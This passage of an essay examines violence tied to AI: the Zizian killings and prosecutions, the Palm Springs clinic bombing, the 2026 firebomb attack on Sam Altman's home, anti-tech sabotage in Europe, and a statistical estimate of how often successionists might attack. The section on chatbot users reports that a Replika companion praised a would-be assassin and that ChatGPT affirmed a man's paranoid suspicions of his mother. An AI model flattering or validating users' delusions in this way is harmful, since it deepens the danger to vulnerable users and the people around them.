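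The next death came two years later, in January 2025, when someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, Border Patrol agents in northern Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt, whom some reports call Felix. Bauckholt and an agent, David Maland, died in the shootout that followed. Two of the six dead belonged to the group. Lind shot one of them, and a federal agent shot the other.

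In February 2025 police in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner complained that strangers had parked trucks near his home. A year later seven people were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026).

| Defendant | Main accusations | Latest reported position |
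|---|---|---|
| Jack "Ziz" LaSota | Federal: having a gun while a fugitive. Maryland: trespassing, gun and drug offenses | Will represent herself in the federal case (November 2026) |
| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: murdering her parents. Federal: lying to a gun dealer. Maryland: as for LaSota | Prosecutors charged her with the murders in June 2026; she denies them |
| Daniel Blank | Maryland: as for LaSota | State charges pending (June 2026) |
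| Teresa Youngblut | Federal: murdering Maland and assaulting two other agents | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no deadline for pretrial motions (July 2026) |
| Suri Dao | California: attempted murder of Lind in 2022, and murder of Borhanian | Case suspended for competency hearings; lawyer says Dao is not guilty (February 2026) |
| Alexander "Somni" Leatham | California: the same charges as Dao | Awaiting trial after several postponements (February 2026) |
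| Maximilian Snyder | California: murdering Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |

Prosecutors brought murder charges over Borhanian's death even though Lind shot her. The Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims* explains that California's felony murder rule lets prosecutors charge people with murder for a death that occurs during their felony, whether or not they meant to kill.

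In June a judge agreed to an evaluation of whether LaSota was mentally fit to stand trial on the federal gun charge. By November 12 she was set to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Defendants must be competent to give up their lawyers, so the judge presumably found her competent. In February, Scolforo and Whittle (2026, *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*) reported that one of the group had left jail on bail. This was most likely Blank, whose parents had been asking the judge to release him.

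The latest reports on these cases mention no convictions. The authorities call LaSota the group's leader, but no prosecutor is known to have charged her with any of the killings. Most claims about who did what are therefore still allegations.

### What LaSota and her friends believed

LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 hoping to help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, and later wrote about this on her blog, *Sinceriously*. She came to believe that the organizations working on the problem were corrupt. In November 2019, she and three others protested in masks and black robes at a Sonoma County retreat held by one of these organizations, the Center for Applied Rationality. They accused its leaders of discriminating against trans women and betraying their mission, among other things. A successionist would instead object to the mission itself.

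The group's strongest convictions were about animals. LaSota thought animals matter morally in the way people do, which would make farming them a crime on an enormous scale. According to Barmann, the group's members believed that AI was going to take control of the Earth, and that humans should want to set an example by how they treat innocent animals.

The argument might be that an AI much more capable than humans would have the kind of power over them that they now have over pigs and chickens. If it learned from human behavior that the strong may do what they like with the weak, people would be in serious trouble. It is far from clear that an AI would draw its morals from how humans behave, but the idea isn't absurd, since today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing. The argument relies on people wanting to be treated well after AI takes over, so it would have little force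 for someone who was content for humans to die out.

Snyder seems to have held similar views. In 2025 he wrote an open letter from jail to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop superintelligence from being built, and urged him to stop eating animals.

LaSota also thought that very few people were good, and she called herself a "Sith", after the villains of *Star Wars*. Contempt for most of humanity could lead someone to want it gone, but such contempt isn't the same as wanting AI to replace humanity. She believed that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests, and Barmann reports that she credited trans women with special intellectual and moral gifts. Someone who believes that some humans are morally gifted has a reason to want those humans to survive.

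LaSota's ideas about conflict seem more relevant to the killings than her ideas about AI. Yudkowsky and other Rationalists had worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and had argued that it can be better to be someone who never gives in to threats. For example, someone who always pays blackmailers $1,000 would lose $10,000 if ten of them made demands. Someone known to fight every demand, at a cost of $5,000 each time, might deter nine of the ten and lose only $5,000, even though fighting a single demand costs more than paying it.

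LaSota and some of her friends stretched this into a general rule of never backing down and answering aggression with overwhelming force. The rule works badly in most real conflicts, because it depends on the other side knowing about it and being willing to change course in response. A landlord who isn't getting his rent will still want his tenants out, and if they fight the police, more police will come. Someone who followed the rule might turn an eviction or a traffic stop into a killing. This is a plausible explanation of some of the deaths, but no court has tested it.

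### The motives that prosecutors allege

None of the motives prosecutors have publicly described involves AI. The 2022 attack in California came out of a dispute between a landlord and his tenants. Prosecutors say Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying about the attack. Barmann notes that Lind died a day after the county district attorney identified him as the only eyewitness to his own stabbing.

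Pennsylvania district attorney Tanner Rouse described a family that had fallen out. Rita Zajko texted her estranged daughter, Michelle, on her birthday to apologize for the rift, and the killers arrived hours later. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports that investigators connected ballistic evidence from the house to shell casings in Michelle Zajko's backyard in Vermont, and found a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong in the killing. If the list is what it appears to be, it is strong evidence about who was involved, but it does little to explain the motive. Rouse said he couldn't "figure out what led to this point". Michelle Zajko denies any role, and has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

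The Vermont case concerns a traffic stop, and AI plays no part in either side's account of it. Officers had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt for days, after the two drew attention at a motel, where they wore black tactical clothing and one carried a gun in a holster. Federal investigators say that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at Maland without warning. Her lawyer emphasizes that agents forced the pair out of the car toward the end of a 36-minute stop and that at least one agent fired, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026).

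The defendants haven't offered AI as an explanation either. The local news site Open Vallejo (2025) reviewed Leatham's court filings and found that she was devoted to veganism, complained that jailers had violated her rights as a transgender woman, and apparently refused to accept the California justice system as legitimate. In handwritten filings, Zajko accuses police and prosecutors of lying and blames the border agents for what happened in Vermont.

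More could come out at trial, since prosecutors usually don't have to prove a motive and may not have disclosed everything they know. But a successionist with a list of targets would presumably include regulators or safety campaigners, while an anti-tech extremist would look for engineers and data centers. Neither would have an ideological reason to choose a landlord in his eighties or a friend's parents.

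### Where the "accelerationist" description came from

The earliest article found to claim that the Zizians wanted AI to win appeared at the end of January 2025, days after Maland's death. Al-Sibai wrote in the Futurism story *Members of AI Fringe Group Arrested for Two Killings* that the Zizians "want to speed up AI's takeover of humanity". The story credits Open Vallejo with connecting the two arrests. It relies on the technology writer David Z. Morris for its account of the group's beliefs, and attributes to him the explanation that LaSota and her friends expected AI to destroy humankind and considered this desirable.

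If that were right, the group would at least have been pro-extinctionist. But Al-Sibai doesn't quote LaSota or anyone else in the group to support it, and one of the story's subheadings, "AI Acceler-Hatin-Ism", seems to contradict it. Courthouse News later described the Zizians as radical vegans and computer savants "who claim AI is a danger to humanity", which fits LaSota's history much better. She moved across the country to help prevent an AI catastrophe, then fell out with the people working to prevent one because she thought they had betrayed the cause, so she is unlikely to have become a pro-extinctionist.

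The description is very likely wrong, and probably came from mistaking a prediction for a wish. The group expected AI to take control of the Earth, and a reporter writing quickly about an obscure and alarming blog could easily take that for enthusiasm. Someone in the group may have come to welcome human extinction, since several members published little and people's views change, but there is no sign that this view contributed to any of the killings.

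Calling the Zizians anti-tech is only a little more accurate. They feared what AI might do, but several of them had trained or worked in computing, and they aren't known to have attacked a laboratory, a data center or anyone for working on technology. The Associated Press usually writes that members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. This description is vaguer than either label but more accurate, though it may still lead readers to overestimate AI's role.

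### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who wanted humanity to end, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic's stored embryos survived. Federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying Bartkus with materials, but Park killed himself in custody before trial.

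Bartkus left a website and a recording to explain himself, so his motive is far clearer than any in the Zizian cases. He was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent first. He drew on three related ideas:

- Antinatalism holds that it is wrong to have children, usually because every life contains suffering that the child never agreed to.
- Pro-mortalism goes further and holds that it is better to die than to go on living, even for people who already exist.
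- Efilism extends the concern with suffering to everything that can feel, including wild animals. The name is "life" spelled backward with "-ism" added, and the YouTuber Gary Mosher popularized it.

Bartkus wrote that once efilists had won the argument, people could begin ridding the planet of life. A fertility clinic was an obvious target for someone with this view, because its purpose is to create new people.

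Most people who hold the milder of these views are peaceful. Benatar, the best-known antinatalist philosopher, thinks coming into existence is always a harm, but that death is usually one too, so his view gives nobody a reason to kill. Antinatalists online condemned the bombing, and Reddit closed its main efilism forum soon afterwards.

An efilist and a successionist could agree that human extinction would be good, but for conflicting reasons. Antinatalists often argue that preventing a possible person's pain is good even though nobody exists to enjoy being spared, but that preventing their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody exists to miss it. Suppose a digital mind would experience 95 points of happiness and 5 points of suffering. Shiller would value its life at 90 points and count creating it as a gain. An efilist who accepted the antinatalist argument would count only the suffering, so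 creating the same mind would be a loss of 5 points.

Efilists sometimes discuss whether they would press a red button that painlessly ended all life, and an efilist might hope that an AI would do the same. But the AI would be a tool, and an efilist would want it to shut itself down afterwards if it could suffer. Investigators said that Bartkus asked a chatbot questions while preparing the attack, which raises concerns about what chatbots will help with but doesn't make him a supporter of AI.

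The bombing shows that someone who thinks extinction would be good can turn to violence. But Bartkus despaired about life and saw nothing worth building, whereas successionists tend to be excited about the future and want to help create it.

Older plots to kill most of humanity also had aims other than replacing it, since the plotters expected some humans to survive. In 1972, Chicago police arrested two students who had formed a group called RISE and allegedly planned to spread disease and then repopulate the world with a select few. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people in its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, expected its own followers to survive an apocalypse.

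### People devoted to a chatbot

Successionists mostly admire machines that don't exist yet. Some people have instead become attached to a chatbot they talk to, and a few have turned violent or allegedly come close.

The earliest well-documented case is Jaswant Singh Chail's. On Christmas Day 2021, he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. Chail was psychotic and believed that Sarai was an angel whom he would rejoin after death. Like LaSota, he called himself a Sith. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. His stated motive was revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar, India, and he had no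 plan for AI to rule anyone or for humans to disappear.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT and had come to think of it as a friend with a soul. He also believed that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him, and ChatGPT's replies often supported these suspicions. His belief that it was more than a program may have made him trust it when he shouldn't have, but he killed his mother because he feared her, not to advance the cause of AI.

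Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, allegedly came closer to using violence on an AI's behalf. According to a lawsuit his father filed against Google in 2026, Gavalas believed that the company's chatbot Gemini was his sentient wife and was being held captive. In September 2025 he allegedly went armed to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that he thought was carrying a robot body for her. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google says that Gemini repeatedly told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line. If the lawsuit is accurate, Gavalas wanted to rescue one particular being, a motive that doesn't depend on any view about whether AI should replace humanity.

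These cases also differ from successionism in that all three men were severely deluded, and became more so while chatbots responded to their messages. Sutton and Shiller reached their conclusions through arguments whose steps a reader can dispute. Successionism could still be dangerous, since people who reason clearly also commit terrible crimes, but a rise in violence by deluded chatbot users would be very little evidence of that. Chatbots sometimes tell users about awakening minds and a coming age of machines, and a deluded person could adopt successionism from such a conversation and act on it. No such case has turned up so far.

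Some admirers of AI want it to rule. The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015 to worship a god based on AI. He told Wired in 2017 that he hoped for a peaceful transition of control over the planet from humans to whatever came next. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Neither he nor his church has any known connection to violence.

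When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users mourned it as a friend or partner, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users again protested and signed petitions. The search found no attack over these withdrawals and no prosecution for threatening one, although a search of public records could miss threats in particular. The protesters mostly wanted to keep a companion, which does not require believing that AI should govern anyone.

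The closest case to an attack over a lost AI happened before either withdrawal. Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida with a history of serious mental illness, fell in love with Juliet, a character he had encountered through ChatGPT. In April 2025 he became convinced that OpenAI had killed her, and he threatened revenge on the company's executives. When his father tried to reason with him about the chatbot, Taylor punched him. His father called the police and warned them that his son was ill. Taylor charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

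Taylor made violent threats for the sake of an AI, but he wanted revenge for someone he loved. He also blamed the people building AI, whom a successionist would ordinarily see as allies. Anyone who believes that an AI company is imprisoning or killing conscious beings has a motive to attack it, even if they don't want AI to replace humans.

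## Who has used violence over AI, and does talk of replacement provoke it?

Opponents of AI have a record of violence that successionists lack. In 2026 a young man who feared that AI would wipe out humanity allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI, and someone fired thirteen rounds into the home of a city councilman who had supported a data center. Anarchists in Europe have sabotaged technology companies and their power supply for years. Some researchers think the industry makes this worse by telling people that AI is inevitable and will change everything. If so, successionists could help provoke violence without wanting any, and people who build AI would be in the most danger.

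### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) identifies the man in *Criminal Complaint* as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. About eighty minutes later, according to Villalobos, he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene, a lighter and more firebombs.

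He was also carrying a three-part document that he had apparently written, according to Villalobos. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he states that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he lists the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He reasons that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to treat his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself.

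If he wrote it, this is unusually good evidence of motive, because he set out his reasons before his arrest. He feared human extinction and wanted to prevent it. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), his online posts moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of AI as an existential threat, and finally to praise for martyrdom. He had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and posted regularly on its Discord server. The group and many other organizations that worry about AI distanced themselves from the attack.

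California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and with trying to murder both Altman and a security guard. Those charges carry penalties of 19 years to life, according to WTOP (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. They allege that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the case "a property crime at best". He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May.

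Much of the dispute concerns his state of mind. Ward told reporters after a July 8 hearing that he had acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but Ward said the defense wasn't pursuing that for now. Courthouse News reported that she had earlier told the court he began seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. The prosecutor complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

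Police have also considered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, over a shot allegedly fired toward the same property. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) refers to "attacks" in the plural, but the shot may have had nothing to do with AI. Axios found no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point.

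### A councilman's home and a mosque

Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city-county council, woke at about 12:45 a.m. on April 6 to find that someone had fired thirteen rounds into his home. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, he had supported a proposed data center in his district, where residents were already protesting its effects on the environment and the neighborhood. A political motive is likely, but it's unclear from the note whether the shooter objected to AI or just didn't want a huge building nearby that would use a lot of water and power.

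AI played a smaller part in the 2026 attack on a San Diego mosque. The manifesto mentioned AI among other grievances, but the attack did not target anyone who builds or sells AI. People who write manifestos often list everything that angers them, and their choice of target is usually a better guide to which grievance mattered most.

### Sabotage in Europe, and the difficulty of counting

Most of the other recent cases come from Europe. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, lists many of them. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that in November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data center in Meudon, France. The cell accused the owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. In January another anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, burned power cables in Berlin and left 45,000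 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. The group described the attack as resistance to fossil fuels and to AI's power-hungry data centers.

On April 3 police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber. The man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. A few days after the arrest, anarchists used incendiary devices at the site of a new technology center in Pisa and at French electrical facilities that supply arms factories.

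The saboteurs mostly gave war, surveillance and the environment as their reasons, and they mostly attacked property. Lubrano cites Europol, the European Union's police agency, which attributes 36 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist terrorists. He notes that such attacks seldom cause casualties. There are exceptions, such as the nanotechnology scientist whom an eco-extremist network killed in Mexico in 2011.

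Nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so any total depends on what one decides to include. In October 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examines the record of anti-AI violence and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. An earlier CSIS report (CSIS, 2025) defined terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by nonstate actors who want to achieve political goals by creating a broad psychological impact. It counted 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year.

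By that definition, the attack on Altman's home would count as terrorism if the allegations are true, since the suspect wanted to change policy and hoped that others would copy him. The Indianapolis shooting is closer to the borderline, because the shooter may only have wanted to frighten one councilman. The definition also doesn't settle whether an attack was about AI:

| Case | Did the stated grievances include AI or data centers? | Was this the main grievance? |
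|---|---|---|
| Altman's home | Yes | Yes, if the writings are the suspect's |
| Gibson's home | Yes | Yes, judging by the note |
| San Diego mosque | Yes | No |
| Berlin power cables | Yes | Shared with fossil fuels |
| Alleged plot against UFC Freedom 250 | Yes, data centers' use of water | No |

Two and five are therefore both defensible counts of attacks over AI in the first half of 2026, though the fifth case is an alleged plot that the FBI stopped. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the first two cases don't by themselves establish a unified movement. Hundreds of local groups in 42 US states were opposing data centers by the end of 2025, nearly all of them through meetings, lawsuits and votes.

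### Why AI attracts this anger

Lubrano argues that anti-technology extremists see technology as a threat to three kinds of security: material (a person's livelihood), ontological (their sense of who they are and of having some control over their life) and existential (the survival of humanity or nature). AI can threaten all three at once, since the same system might take someone's job, make their skills seem worthless and, if the warnings are right, eventually kill them. Extremists also tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine" of interdependent parts, so they may regard an attack on any part as an attack on the whole.

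Lubrano finds that they choose two sorts of target. They attack people, such as executives and researchers, hoping to inspire imitators, and infrastructure, hoping to bring down technological civilization by breaking something it can't do without. He calls the second approach accelerationist, in the militant sense of the word.

His warnings came before the attacks on Altman and Gibson. The National (2025) reported in August that he thought data centers could become targets. In November, The Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common narratives in online discussions opposing the centers. Attacks on infrastructure were already foreseeable, since the Vulkangruppe had halted production at Tesla's German factory in 2024 by attacking its power supply.

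Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has tried to explain why AI in particular might produce violence. He sorts grievances about AI into those concerning the economy, the power of governments and other institutions, and people's personal lives. A worker may lose a job to a machine, lobbyists may block rules that a town voted for, and a parent may lose a child who had confided in a chatbot.

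These people often can't find anyone to hold responsible, which Veilleux-Lepage calls the "accountability gap". Suppose an algorithm rejects someone's claim for disability benefits. The engineers who designed it had never heard of the claimant, the company that sold it didn't decide the case, and the clerk who passes on the result can't change it. The claimant is still angry, and may target whatever makes AI visible, such as a famous executive, a local official or a data center. AI is also spreading faster than courts and regulators can adapt. Veilleux-Lepage considers the belief that lawful channels are closed to be the most consistent precondition for political violence.

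He expects attackers to move on to easier targets as the obvious ones hire guards. Chief executives can afford protection, but researchers on open campuses and councilmen like Gibson generally can't.

The accountability gap explains Moreno-Gama's case less well than others, because he allegedly carried a list of the people he blamed, and the harm he feared hadn't happened yet. Veilleux-Lepage allows for this by treating fear of extinction as a separate kind of grievance, about the future. His theory is hard to refute, because an attack on an executive, an official or a building would fit it equally well. He also accepts that grievance is far from enough to explain violence. Hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, and only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over them. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding whom to protect than for predicting who will attack.

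### "Anti-tech extremism" as an official category

American agencies had no obvious category for these cases. In their public assessments, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have sorted domestic terrorism into five groups: racial or ethnic hatred, hostility to government, animal rights and the environment, abortion, and everything else. Analysts have often put even Kaczynski among the environmentalists, although his campaign was against technology.

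By the middle of 2026, officials were warning of an emerging threat under a new label, "anti-tech extremism". SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) describes the warnings, which appear in unpublished reports from the FBI, Homeland Security and the regional centers where police forces share intelligence. Wired had obtained the reports. One of them, from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, warns that widespread use of AI may lead to large protests that turn into civil unrest. The news story *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* lists as background one kind of crime, attacks on chief executives, along with legal protests against data centers and fear of losing jobs to AI.

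The label has little legal force. Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama under ordinary laws against attempted murder, arson and firebombs, and didn't need to call him an extremist. The label has more effect on whom the authorities watch. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* reports that More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism group, appears in intelligence reports for covering a data center's effects on a Georgia community. The headline overstates the evidence, since a mention in a report is not an accusation of terrorism. But it is hard to see why the police need a file on journalists who cover a local dispute. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund describes the reports as part of a long tradition of official suspicion of protest.

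HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* recommends that analysts treat mobilization against AI as a distinct subject because its "ecosystem" has already produced one attacker with a manifesto and a list of targets, not because the movement itself is violent. Almost any large political cause would meet that standard. Police can investigate threats and people who gather weapons without monitoring everyone who shares a suspect's opinions.

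Monitoring critics could also backfire. If Veilleux-Lepage is right that people turn to violence when they think lawful channels are closed, treating lawful critics as suspects would help convince them that those channels are closed. He and Lubrano warn against equating campaigns for regulation with extremism. At a panel in Washington in July 2026, which The National covered, Veilleux-Lepage defended New York State's moratorium on new data centers. He said pausing construction while officials publish studies of the environmental effects helps narrow the accountability gap.

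None of the official categories described here is meant for people who favor AI succession. "Anti-tech" describes their opponents. The closest category is probably "nihilistic violent extremism", which the FBI began using in 2025 for people who hate society and want it to collapse. The Palm Springs bomber might fit that description, but a successionist would not, because a successionist needs technological society to keep running. A successionist attack would therefore most likely fall under "everything else". No such attack is known to have happened, so there is little reason to create a category for one.

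### Does talk of replacement provoke attacks?

At the July panel, Veilleux-Lepage blamed some of the desperation on "AI evangelism", meaning claims that the technology is "going to change everything". He argued that executives who describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable inflame grievances among people whom extremists could recruit.

He was talking mainly about jobs and rapid social change, and executives have given people plenty of reason to worry about those. Altman has said that some categories of job could be "totally, totally gone", and Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Successionists make a different claim, that AI should replace humanity, and a worker who fears losing a job to software may never have heard of Sutton or Faggella. So evidence that talk of job losses makes people angry doesn't show that successionism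 does.

Lubrano's categories help explain how successionism could still provoke someone to violence. Telling people that humanity is a stage on the way to something better threatens their sense of their own worth, and telling them that extinction would be acceptable also threatens their sense of safety. A frightened reader might conclude that the people building AI know it could kill everyone and don't mind, and so see AI executives more as murderers than as reckless businessmen.

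The known writings give little support to the idea that talk of replacement provokes violence. The passages Villalobos quotes from Moreno-Gama's document are about the danger of extinction, and none mentions people who would welcome it. In a Substack post, Moreno-Gama had warned that the race to build advanced intelligence would probably end in human extinction, a fear he shared with many AI safety researchers and some heads of AI companies. The Indianapolis note was about data centers. The anarchists in France and Germany wrote about weapons, surveillance and fossil fuels.

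The killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 is easier to identify as an influence on the Altman attack. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that months before the attack, Moreno-Gama suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview, referring to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing Thompson. In an Emerson College poll from the month of the killing, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called it at least somewhat acceptable. Unlike a philosophical essay about horseshoe crabs, an admired killer gives an angry person a method and the hope of an audience.

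The reasoning behind the attack is also closer to AI safety writing than to successionism. Veilleux-Lepage points out that safety researchers name a catastrophic harm, explain how it could happen, say who is responsible and admit that governments are failing to prevent it. An attacker only has to add that lawful action is now useless. This doesn't make the researchers responsible for the attack, since they may be right about the danger and nearly all of them reject violence. But anyone who blames successionists for frightening people has to explain why those who warn of extinction aren't more to blame.

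Claims that nothing can stop AI could discourage its opponents from using violence, and they also give successionists little reason to use it. But people who take these claims to mean only that laws and elections can't stop AI may decide that violence is the only option left. How people interpret the claims probably depends on how much they already distrust politicians.

Anti-technology violence also happens without talk of replacing humanity. Kaczynski began his campaign in 1978, ten years before *Mind Children* was published. In 2020 people destroyed or damaged about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain, many of them believing a false theory that 5G signals spread COVID-19.

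None of this rules out a small effect, which would be very hard to detect. If Musk's "bootloader" post, with its 5.6 million views, moved one viewer in ten million to violence, it would probably lead to no attacks. A rise in attacks wouldn't prove much either. If the United States averaged two attacks over AI a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven.

Better evidence could come from trials, which may reveal what defendants read and when. The timing matters because someone who has already decided to attack may look for quotations to justify it. Researchers could also randomly assign people to read a successionist essay, a warning about extinction or an article on an unrelated subject, and then ask how they feel about violence against AI executives. That would measure the effect on attitudes, though very few people who condone violence ever commit it. Researchers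 could also compare attackers with people who read the same material and stayed peaceful.

Much of the recent publicity for replacement came too late to explain the spring attacks. Musk's post appeared in October 2026, and AI companies began arguing about handover in November. The claim that talk of replacement provokes violence has no direct support yet. It would have some if a person who later attacked an AI company had cited the post or the argument as a reason before the attack.

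## How likely is violence from this movement?

Successionists are not known to have carried out any attacks. That may be because they are peaceful, or only because the movement is small and new. To estimate the danger, we also have to consider whether they have the motive, capability and opportunity for violence, and what similar movements have done.

### What four clean years rule out

Suppose a movement's attacks happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year that stays the same. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is then

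$$P(\text{no attacks}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A clean record is less likely the higher the rate of violence. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate $\lambda$ that would make the chance of a clean record less than 5 percent. The highest remaining rate satisfies $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$, where $T$ is the length of the record, so $\lambda = \ln 20 / T$, or about $3/T$.

Successionism has had something like a movement around it only since e/acc began in 2022. With $T = 4$, the limit is 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months. Lower rates fit the record more comfortably:

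| True average rate | Chance of no attacks in four years |
|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 67% |
| One every 4 years | 37% |
| One every 2 years | 14% |
| One every 16 months | 5% |

A movement that attacked someone every four years would be a serious problem, yet it would have a better than one-in-three chance of having attacked no one so far. Counting from 1988, when Moravec published *Mind Children*, lowers the upper limit on the rate to about one attack every 13 years. But for most of that time only a handful of writers and roboticists held the view, and their nonviolence is weak evidence about the larger, younger group that holds it online.

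Medical researchers have the same problem with small trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) describes a hypothetical trial in which seven patients receive an experimental treatment to prevent hearing loss from a cancer drug. If none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90 percent confident only that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31 percent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

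Nobody knows how many successionists there are, but the upper limit on the movement's attack rate doesn't depend on their number. If there are 500, they have lived through 2,000 person-years without an attack, so the limit is 3/2,000 attacks a year for each person, or 0.75 a year for the whole movement. If there are 50,000, the limit for each person is a hundred times lower, but the limit for the movement is still 0.75. The number of adherents does matter for deciding how wary to be of any one of them. It also matters for the future, since a movement that doubled in size would have twice as many attacks if its new members were as dangerous as the old ones.

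Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats attacks as independent, but they often inspire imitators and so come in clusters. We can therefore infer little from a quiet period before the first attack about what would follow it. The model also assumes that a search would find every attack. If a search would find only half, the limit doubles to 1.5 a year.

The calculation shows only which rates the record can't exclude, so it would also be a mistake to read 0.75 as a forecast. We need other evidence to judge which of those rates are likely.

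### Reasons to want everyone dead

The most extreme possibility is existential terrorism, in which a group or individual tries to destroy humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, published by Cambridge University Press, ask why anyone would attempt it. They think that among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to. What reassures them is that one person would find it much harder than a group would, and a group needs a reason that all its members share. Few ideologies supply one. They describe three that might:

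- Cathartic utopianism holds that the present world is corrupt and has to be destroyed before a better one can arise.
- Extreme environmentalism holds that humans, or at least human civilization, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- Strong negative utilitarianism gives such priority to preventing suffering that ending all human life could look like a kindness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart called someone who acted on this a "benevolent world-exploder".

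Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the last of these. Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, came close two years later, though he seems to have had no plan for destroying humanity beyond attacking one clinic and hoping others would agree with him.

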